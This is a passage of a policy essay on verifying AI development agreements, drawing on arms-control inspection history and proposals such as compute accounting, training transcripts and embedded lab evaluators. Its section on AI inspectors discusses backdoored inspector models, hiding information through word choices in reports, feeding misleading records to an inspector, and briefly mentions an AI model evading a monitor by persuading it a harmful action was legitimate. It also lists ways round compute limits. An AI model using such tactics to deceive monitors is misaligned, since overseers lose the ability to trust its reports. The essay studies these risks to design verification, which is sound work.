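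A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how the window can close. Let t be the chance that monitoring catches a project that crosses the threshold. The project gains 30 if it crosses unnoticed and loses 50 if the rival catches it. It has no incentive to cross if 50t is at least 30(1 − t), so t must be at least 0.375. The agreement is worth 20 to the rival. What the rival learns from inspections would be worth gt to it if it broke the agreement, where g measures how much the inspections leak. The rival keeps the agreement if gt is no more than 20, so t can be at most 20/g. If g is above about 53, this maximum is below 0.375 and no value of t meets both conditions.

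If g is 40, the maximum is 0.5, and any level of monitoring between 0.375 and 0.5 works. If g is 80, the maximum is 0.25 and the window is empty, because any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would give the rival too much reason to attack. The window closes once g passes about 53. A stronger temptation to cheat can also close it. If crossing unnoticed were worth 60 instead of 30, the minimum would rise to about 0.55, which would leak too much even when g is 40.

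In the full model, the maximum depends on what each side could gain by breaking the agreement. The monitoring state could attack while the other is still open to inspection, and the other could shut out the monitors and then arm. The agreement lasts only if peace is valuable enough to give each side at least what it could gain this way.

Coe and Vaynman's account also suggests that agreements are harder to reach when weapons are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because they need more monitoring. Agreements are also harder when the same sites hold other secrets, because states can accept less monitoring there. If openness gave the monitoring state no advantage in a conflict, some level of monitoring short of certain detection would always be enough to support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

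Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove in their appendix that, without an agreement, a state stays closed even if everyone already knows it is arming. Its intentions are no longer secret, but openness would weaken it in a conflict.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq complied, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered the nuclear programme. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons and materials it had not declared, along with records that could have proved their destruction. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on captured Iraqi records, cites a CIA finding that this left Iraq without convincing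 evidence when it later tried to show compliance. An AI project that deletes its training records could also be left unable to prove that it complied.

Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, so the United States could not rely on its own intelligence and needed intrusive inspections. But Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein could not safely accept them, because the United States was also helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam.

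Saddam's fear had some basis. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the belief that Iraq still had them contributed to the 2003 invasion.

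Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. *Sanctions with Inspectors* gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that Iraq's leaders held back mainly because they came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. After Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq released many documents about its past programmes. The new details made the inspectors more suspicious, and the sanctions stayed. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The chapter treats fears for the regime's security as important mainly from 1998, by which time Washington was openly seeking a new Iraqi government.

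On this account, better protection of Saddam's secrets would not have been enough, because he also needed a believable promise that the pressure would stop. Both explanations can be true of the last years before the war, when the inspections looked dangerous and Iraq had been promised nothing in return. An AI project that once crossed the threshold and has since complied would have both worries, because an honest record that proved its present compliance would also prove its past offence.

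### When inspection tells a rival where to strike

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The Arms Control Association reports that they ordered the attack on 13 December in anticipation of a critical UNSCOM report, which arrived two days later.

*Operation DESERT FOX* (Conversino, 2005) describes how the inspectors' work helped plan the strikes on Iraq. Eleven of the about 100 targets on the final list were weapons factories and research sites, nearly all connected with missiles. UNSCOM had recorded where in these facilities Iraq kept the equipment that would be hardest to replace under sanctions. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, eventually estimated that the strikes had set the missile programme back by two years. But the inspectors had left, and a later US investigation found that Iraq's missile work then sped up.

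Satellites can already find a large data centre. An inspector could also reveal which transformers and cooling pumps would take longest to replace, which hall holds the newest chips, and where the project keeps its spare checkpoints.

Such details can lower the rival's cutoff for attacking, c/L. Suppose that what the inspectors learn makes sabotage easier, so that c falls from 20 to 8 while L stays at 100. The cutoff falls from 0.20 to 0.08, so the rival must trust the project more than before to be deterred. If the rival's belief was 0.15 before the inspection, it had no reason to attack. If the project passes and the belief falls to 0.10, the rival trusts the project more but now has a reason to attack, because 0.10 is above the new cutoff.

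A more thorough inspection could make up for the leak. Suppose the rival initially sees a 0.3 probability that the project is over the threshold, and the inspection never fails a compliant project. For a pass to lower that probability to the cutoff, the inspection must catch 42% of over-threshold projects if nothing leaks, and 80% with the leak.

The leak may also last longer than the reassurance, because the rival's trust declines between inspections while its knowledge of the site stays useful until the project rebuilds. In the earlier example with a 2% monthly chance of crossing, a fully accepted proof protects the project for about eleven months, but the lower cutoff shortens that to about four.

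Inspection can still make an attack less likely overall. Vaynman and Volpe recount that in 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But the officials also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. Inspecting civil reactors revealed little about West Germany's defences. In the model's terms, inspection greatly lowered the rival's belief that West Germany was building a bomb and made an attack only slightly easier.

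The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed a similar logic. It provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman suggest that easy access to the bases might have given the United States valuable targeting information. They defend the gap, arguing that imperfect monitoring can support an agreement and that Iran might have found perfect monitoring too dangerous.

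### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's second case covers the years between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so verification would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them.

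Britain was afraid of looking weak, because inspectors would have discovered that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had guaranteed France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the guarantee would lose its value once the French saw how little Britain had to back it up. An AI project might have a similar reason to hide its weaknesses from friends as well as enemies, especially if investors or allied governments believe it is further ahead than it is.

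During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was an exception because it banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. It later proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted the remaining risk.

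Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three rivalries account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share indicates how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Vaynman and Volpe also offer a different explanation for the success of SALT I, the 1972 agreement on long-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. But satellites had already located the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. At that time, Soviet military missiles and space rockets were hard to tell apart because they used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different, so the United States no longer needed inspectors to distinguish them.

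### Disputes over the theory

Politics may matter more than the model allows. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley says neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and opponents of a treaty can always demand more certainty. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is so difficult because the trade-off is usually severe, so each state refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. This seems right about hawks who want assurance, but those who oppose any agreement would find another objection.

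Governments can also change their minds about how much secrecy they need. Egel and Vaynman say in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that Soviet leaders did so in the mid-1980s. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders had concluded that their generals were using secrecy to cover up waste and incompetence. Such changes could make the theory too easy to defend, since any failed agreement can be put down to a severe trade-off and any success to a mild one. Coe and Vaynman address this by testing the theory against what officials thought at the time, although their evidence on the Soviet change of mind comes partly from memoirs.

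Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. UNSCOM was supposed to be such an inspector in Iraq, but its experience there shows how difficult this is to achieve.

Daley thinks better technology, another possible remedy, could backfire. AI tools that help a monitor find a forbidden training run also help it infer secrets from permitted data. A worried project then releases less, which leaves the rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. In terms of the window, better tools help only if they improve detection faster than they increase g.

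Some of the model's simplifications fit AI poorly. Coe and Vaynman leave out false alarms, though they say that a modest number would not change the results and that more would make agreements harder. They also treat the budgetary cost of monitoring as negligible next to the cost of arming or war. This is reasonable for a state, but the cost would not be negligible for a company that has to pause a billion-dollar cluster for an inspection.

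### Where AI training falls

Almost any technology has both civilian and military uses, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features determine how much this complicates an agreement. One is how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart, which affects how much monitoring the agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector would see. They tested this argument on 24 technologies.

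| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft. Agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology. Intrusive inspections, but of a narrow industry | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone" and expect AI to end up there, though AI was not one of the cases they tested. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside, so a monitor would need access to their inner workings, and the same algorithms will be used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what they build, but admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.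 That would not reassure a rival that fears superintelligence and wants to stop a project before it succeeds.

Daley is more hopeful about training. A large cluster is an industrial plant, so training is easier to observe than software in general, though the same cluster may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

How much a verifier must learn depends largely on how the parties state the threshold. If they forbid military AI or automated AI research, the verifier has to know what the computation is for, and training falls in the dead zone. If they limit the compute in a single run, the verifier still has to tell one large run from many small jobs, but doesn't need to know whether the model will design weapons or answer customers' questions. A compute limit therefore makes training somewhat more like warships and aircraft, on which states have managed to reach agreements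 by restricting what inspectors could see.

Inspectors checking a compute limit could still see other secrets in the building. A project could reduce that exposure by keeping its largest training runs in a separate hall, away from customers' data and military work, much as civil reactors are kept apart from air bases. But it could not then easily lend the hall's idle chips to other work, and its rival would know exactly which hall to attack.

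## Inspection by people and by AI systems

Even if a project moves its largest training runs into a separate hall, someone still has to go in and inspect it. Arms-control negotiators have worked on the same problem for decades and have found several ways to let inspectors check a sensitive site without learning much else about it.

### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it has no right to refuse. But it can negotiate what the inspectors see, an arrangement called *managed access*. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may admit only one member of the team to the most sensitive areas.

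In return, wherever the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object has nothing to do with chemical weapons. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The host may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Suppose a site has 200 similar rooms and the host is making weapons in ten of them. An inspector who opens nine rooms at random has a 38% chance of finding at least one of the ten. That is just above the 37.5% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example of the transparency window, and the host keeps 191 rooms closed. If the host needs only one room for its weapons, the chance of finding it falls to 4.5%.

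Random selection suits AI training because a large run occupies many racks of chips at once. If a run takes up half the racks in a hall, five racks chosen at random will include at least one from the run about 97% of the time. But a rack looks the same whatever it computes, so looking at it proves little.

Chemical weapons inspectors can partly protect a company's secrets when they analyse a sample. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host limit the analysis to whether the sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products. The inspectors' software can compare the sample with a library of those chemicals and display only the matches, so the company's secret ingredients never appear on the screen. It is uncertain how well all this would work in a crisis, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years and inspectors have practised the procedure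 only in exercises.

### Information barriers

The radiation from a nuclear warhead can show an expert what the warhead contains and something about how its designers built it, so the measurement itself is secret. An *information barrier* is a device that takes such a measurement, processes it inside a sealed box, and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed this idea in the Trilateral Initiative. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container. A computer then checked whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade (less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239), and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. Lights showed the inspector the results without revealing the measurements.

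The host worries that the box stores or transmits the readings, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch turns on the green light. Taking the box apart afterwards would settle the inspector's doubts, but by then it has held secret data, so the host will not release it.

One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose which one to use. Suppose the host supplies ten and has rigged one. The inspector picks one to use and dismantles the other nine, so the rigging has a one in ten chance of going undetected. If the host rigs more than one, the inspector is certain to find a rigged box among the nine.

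Such a barrier also tests only a few properties, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium of the right size would pass even if the real warhead was still on its missile.

### The zero-knowledge warhead protocol

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a test in which no instrument ever records the secret, so there is nothing for a box to hide. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. Their test checks whether an item is the same as a reference warhead:

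1. The inspectors choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile. A state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes, so the inspectors accept this one as the reference.
2. The host presents a second item that it says is of the same type. Both stay inside closed containers.
3. In private, the host prepares two sets of detectors. Each detector holds a gel full of tiny droplets, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a lasting bubble. The host knows how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. It puts enough bubbles in each detector beforehand to bring the total to the number that would form with nothing in the way.
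4. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the item.
5. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, and the inspectors count the bubbles. If the two objects match, every detector shows the same total, apart from random scatter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 bubbles would form at one position with nothing in the way, and that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to form 1,800. The host preloads 3,200 bubbles at that position. A genuine warhead brings the total to about 5,000, the same as at every other position, so the inspectors learn nothing about the shape inside. A fake that lets through enough neutrons to form 2,300 brings the total to 5,500. Random scatter at this level is about 71, the square root of 5,000, so a difference of 500 is far too large to be chance.

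If the host preloaded exactly 3,200 bubbles every time, the scatter could reveal the secret. Only the 1,800 new bubbles would vary, so the total would scatter by about 42 instead of 71, and an inspector who saw enough repeats could work out the 1,800. The host therefore lets the preload vary at random too, in the same way that neutron counts do. The total then scatters by 71 everywhere, whatever is in the container.

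A cheating host could prepare one set of detectors to match a fake. But it must do this before the inspectors choose where each set goes, and half the time they will put that set behind the reference, where the totals come out uneven. Over ten independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024.

The design stays secret only if the item is genuine and correctly positioned. When the two objects differ, the uneven totals show where they differ, so even an honest host could reveal part of a warhead's design by placing it slightly crooked.

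Two experiments have tested the approach on harmless objects. In one, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*) arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium into a "true" pattern and several false ones, then fired neutrons at each. With the true pattern, the preloaded bubbles and the new ones added up to the number produced with no object present. Patterns that differed substantially from the true one gave clearly different totals.

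Measuring the neutrons that pass straight through an object is a poor way to tell one isotope of a metal from another, and a cheat might exploit this. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) describes a test of another method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers used a beam of photons with energies up to 2.52 million electronvolts, which makes each isotope emit light at its own energies. The beam passed through the object and then through a foil that masks the signal. In a real inspection, only the host would know what the foil contained. The detectors recorded the combined signal, which allowed the researchers to tell stand-ins containing uranium from hoaxes in which lead replaced it. Neither team tested a real warhead.

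Much of this has no counterpart in AI. The warhead test needs a genuine warhead as a reference, and there is no standard "compliant training run" to compare others with. The test checks whether two objects match, which anyone can do for software by comparing file hashes. It is harder to establish what a project's chips did, because a computer's owner can program it to report anything. The way neutrons pass through metal is much harder to manipulate. The warhead test also cannot rule out the existence of other warheads, just as a compliant training run does not rule out undeclared compute.

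The order of events does carry over. The host commits itself first and the inspector then chooses at random, so a project that does not know which records a verifier will pick has to keep all of them accurate.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies already give some outside evaluators access, mostly to test whether a model is safe rather than to verify compliance. The evaluators publish their findings for the public and the company's own government. The terms of their access are still the best evidence of what a frontier developer will let an outsider see.

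Outside testers worked under strict terms until recently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included extracts from its contracts with them. The company reviewed and approved what testers published, and it treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. A few months later, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described a pilot in which its publisher, the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning.

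In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute or training, so it shows the evidence to a third party, which publishes conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace.

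Anthropic still withholds customers' data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, and a leak would do a lot of harm while the information rarely matters to a risk assessment. The six METR evaluators work under an enforceable contract and apart from METR's other staff.

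OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

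| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | What the company can remove | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Selected models, some before release | Anything confidential | Only what OpenAI approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools and systems | Material in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Its risk analysis, with no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports. Staff conversations count only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish the point independently |
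| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results on released models only |

All three evaluators in the lower rows may say publicly how the restrictions affected their work. This right matters because redactions can be extensive. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed two weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential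 information that could accelerate other developers.

That second subject is close to the "intelligence recursion" that a rival would most want to rule out, and it is also where the company had the most to hide. Outsiders were given the conclusion but had to trust METR for much of the rest.

OpenAI's restrictions apply more to what evaluators can see. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited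 Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. A rival verifier offered the same terms could well make the same complaint and be less willing to accept the limits.

The White House has also asked for outside checks. On 29 September 2026, technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in which they agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

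### Why a rival may not believe them

The accord's auditors would not address a foreign rival's main concern, because a government that fears American dominance worries about a system that works exactly as its designers intended. The embedded evaluators also study only the models and records that a company shows them, and nobody has asked them to search for a second, undisclosed data centre.

Outside inspectors also depend on the company and its government. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team in advance. Anthropic decides what falls within its redaction categories. The US government does not direct METR, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it would stop METR from publishing proof that an American project had crossed the threshold.

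In the sabotage model's earlier example, an inspection had to catch 42% of over-threshold projects for a pass to deter the rival. Suppose an evaluator would catch 90% of them if free to report. The rival attacks despite a pass if it thinks the chance of a cover-up is more than 54%. If the evaluator missed nothing, that figure would rise only to 58%. Better access and more staff therefore do little to deter a rival that doubts the evaluator's independence.

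No company would give a rival's inspectors the access that METR has at Anthropic, because people cannot forget what they have seen and their employers become targets for attackers. METR allows only approved software on its computers and encrypts some sensitive material so that only authorised machines can read it (METR, 2026). Attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses (METR, 2026).

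### AI inspectors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI systems could do the inspecting, though it calls the idea speculative. An AI inspector would read a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was complying. The appeal is that the project could delete the inspector afterwards, along with everything it had read, whereas a human inspector would remember some of it.

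*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general version. Two parties who do not trust each other give their private data to a model, which works out an agreed answer. In a classic example of such a problem, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptography can already solve this problem, but it is hard to apply to questions that take judgement, such as whether a code base contains a forbidden experiment. The model would keep no memory between tasks, and its inputs and outputs would be tightly controlled. This approach can handle harder questions, but it lacks the mathematical guarantees of cryptography and relies on the model behaving as intended.

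In an inspection, the project and the verifier would first agree on an AI model, a question and a short list of permitted answers. They would load the model onto a machine inside the project's building with no outside connection. The model would read records supplied by the project and might request more. At a fixed time, the machine would release one of the permitted answers, and the project would then wipe the machine.

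The two sides have to trust different things. To protect its secrets, the project mainly has to trust the machine, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information however the model behaves. If the rival had secretly trained the inspector to leak a 256-bit encryption key, sending it at one verdict a month would take more than 21 years. A written report is far more dangerous because a choice between two synonyms can carry one bit. A report with 256 such choices could contain the whole key and still read normally.

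Even one bit can do harm if the rival chooses what it reveals. A rigged inspector might fail only those sites where it finds military work. Honest verdicts also leak information if the verifier may keep asking questions. It could ask whether the run used less than half the limit, then whether it used less than a quarter, and ten such questions would narrow the figure to about a thousandth of the original range. The parties should therefore fix the questions and their number in advance.

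The verifier has to trust the model that does the inspecting. If an American company trained it, China will suspect a hidden trigger that makes it pass American projects. Examining the model may not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. Each side could instead supply its own model, and a project would pass only if both models passed it. This protects the verifier from a model rigged to pass projects, but the verifier could still rig its own model to fail a compliant one.

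Honest mistakes would also be a problem. Suppose an AI inspector wrongly fails a compliant project in 2% of inspections. If the errors are independent, a compliant project inspected monthly has about a 22% chance of at least one false failure in a year. Because a failure can lead to sabotage, the project will insist on an appeal before anyone acts. The appeal would probably go to human inspectors with more access, so the project could reveal much of what the AI inspector was meant to protect.

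The project could also try to deceive the inspector, because it controls everything the inspector reads. It might leave out records, supply code that never ran, or write misleading explanations into the files. This worry has some basis in experience. According to 春夏冬, the METR review by Jurkovic and colleagues criticised one of Anthropic's tests for omitting tactics such as persuading a monitoring system that a harmful action was legitimate, and real incidents have since involved such tactics. In those cases an AI model was evading the monitor, and a state programme could put far more effort into deceiving an inspector.

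A project with its own copy of the AI inspector could test records on it until it found some that passed. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but the project would then have to let in software it had never examined. As a compromise, both sides could examine a large set of models and choose one at random on the day of the inspection. To be confident of passing, the project would then need records that fooled most of the models, though similar models may be fooled by the same records. Checks that don't rely on the model help more. If the project has already committed to its records, it cannot rewrite them to suit the inspector, and evidence from the hardware can show whether the code the project supplied is the code that ran.

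The question also needs a definite answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone can cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. If an inspector reported only whether a project was "dangerous", a rival could not tell whether the inspector's standard for danger matched its own. There is much less room to disagree about whether a particular run stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

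## Turning a threshold into a claim that can be checked

The parties first have to state the threshold exactly, because nobody can prove compliance with an unstated limit. "We are not racing to superintelligence" is too vague to check. "No training run on our declared chips used more than 10^26 FLOP between January and June 2027" is much easier to check, although the two sides could still argue about what counts as a run. Most proposals use one of four kinds of claim.

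| Claim | What the project must show | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded a set amount of compute | How many chips ran, for how long, and which jobs belonged to the same run | Little beyond an upper limit on the largest run |
| AI research took no more than a set share of compute | What every job was for | A few percentages to the public, but much of the research programme to the auditor |
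| The chips only ran permitted models and trained nothing | That the work on each chip matches a model on an agreed list | Which models are in use and how busy they are |
| No model exceeded a set level of capability | Honest test results for every model, including unreleased ones | How good the project's secret models are |

### Counting training compute

The compute in a training run is the number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. If 20,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilisation, they perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second in total. They reach 10^26 FLOP after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

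A verifier can count chips, look up their peak speed and see how long they drew power. Utilisation is harder to check, because it depends on how well the project's engineers have written their software. A cautious verifier will assume 100%, so the same cluster hits the limit after 58 days. If the project can prove that utilisation stayed below 50%, it gets 116 days. A project that keeps its utilisation secret therefore has to train less than the limit allows.

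A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works on, with less precise numbers allowing higher speeds. Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that chips usually run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. The agreement therefore has to state the precision of the operations it counts.

It also has to define a run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities of this sort create loopholes, and propose seven principles for accounting standards that would be harder to game. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways around a training limit:

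- *Fine-tuning* improves an existing model with a relatively small amount of extra training.
- *Model reuse* includes training a new model on an older one's outputs, so that the new run benefits from compute spent earlier.
- *Model expansion* enlarges a trained model instead of starting again from random weights.
- *Inference*, which means running a finished model, can improve its answers if the model spends more compute on each one.

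A project could also split one big run into pieces. Five runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting from the weights saved by the one before, add up to 10^26 FLOP, though no single run comes near that total. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider how a cloud provider could detect this and are fairly optimistic. The claim should count all the compute that went into a model's weights, whichever run it came from.

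### The training transcript

The formula gives the most computation a cluster could have done. To show what the cluster actually did, a project needs records that it cannot easily fake. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for this, intended to let governments detect a forbidden training run without making developers disclose their models or data.

In this design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Weights keep changing during training but stay fixed when a model is only answering questions, so the snapshots indicate what work the chip was doing. The project also keeps a *training transcript*, a committed record of the data, code, settings and checkpoints of each run.

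Inspectors then choose chips at random. For each snapshot they find, the project must supply the matching transcript. Both sides use hashes of these files to check together, without revealing the contents, that retraining from the transcript would very probably produce that snapshot, and that no other valid transcript would. A transcript that passes also establishes the number of weights and tokens, from which the inspectors can calculate the compute. Shavit points out that the same records could support other rules, such as a limit on how much of the training used reinforcement learning.

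As with racks in a hall, a small random sample is enough to catch a large run. Suppose a project has 100,000 chips and secretly used 20,000 of them for one. A random sample of 20 chips has a 99% chance of including at least one of those 20,000. If the project used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. But 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the speed in the earlier example.

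Shavit assumed that the project would break the rules only if it could still appear compliant, which is reasonable for a state that fears sabotage. But the design had serious gaps. Owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design required, and governments would have to track new chips from the factory to prevent secret stockpiling. The verifier also had to trust the chip's own software to save accurate snapshots.

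Later designs are meant to remove that last requirement. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's network, and rerunning computations to check what the project declares. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also calls for evidence about each job, in a form that the project cannot later match to a different job. It argues that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, reveal too little about whether a project kept to the rules.

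### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A limit on single runs still lets a project carry out thousands of small experiments, which are where better training methods come from. A rival that fears an intelligence recursion will want to limit those experiments too.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested a way to do this. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the chips they can see did what the company claims, and would look for computation elsewhere.

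Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs these disclosures, because the obvious way to break a rule is to do the forbidden work where nobody is looking. Even a rule about safety monitoring achieves little if the project can turn it off on some of its machines.

In a companion proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the company logs every job's chip-hours and chip type. For research jobs, it also logs the owner, the code and datasets, and any AI agent that started the job. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and publishes each group's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor verifies the shares.

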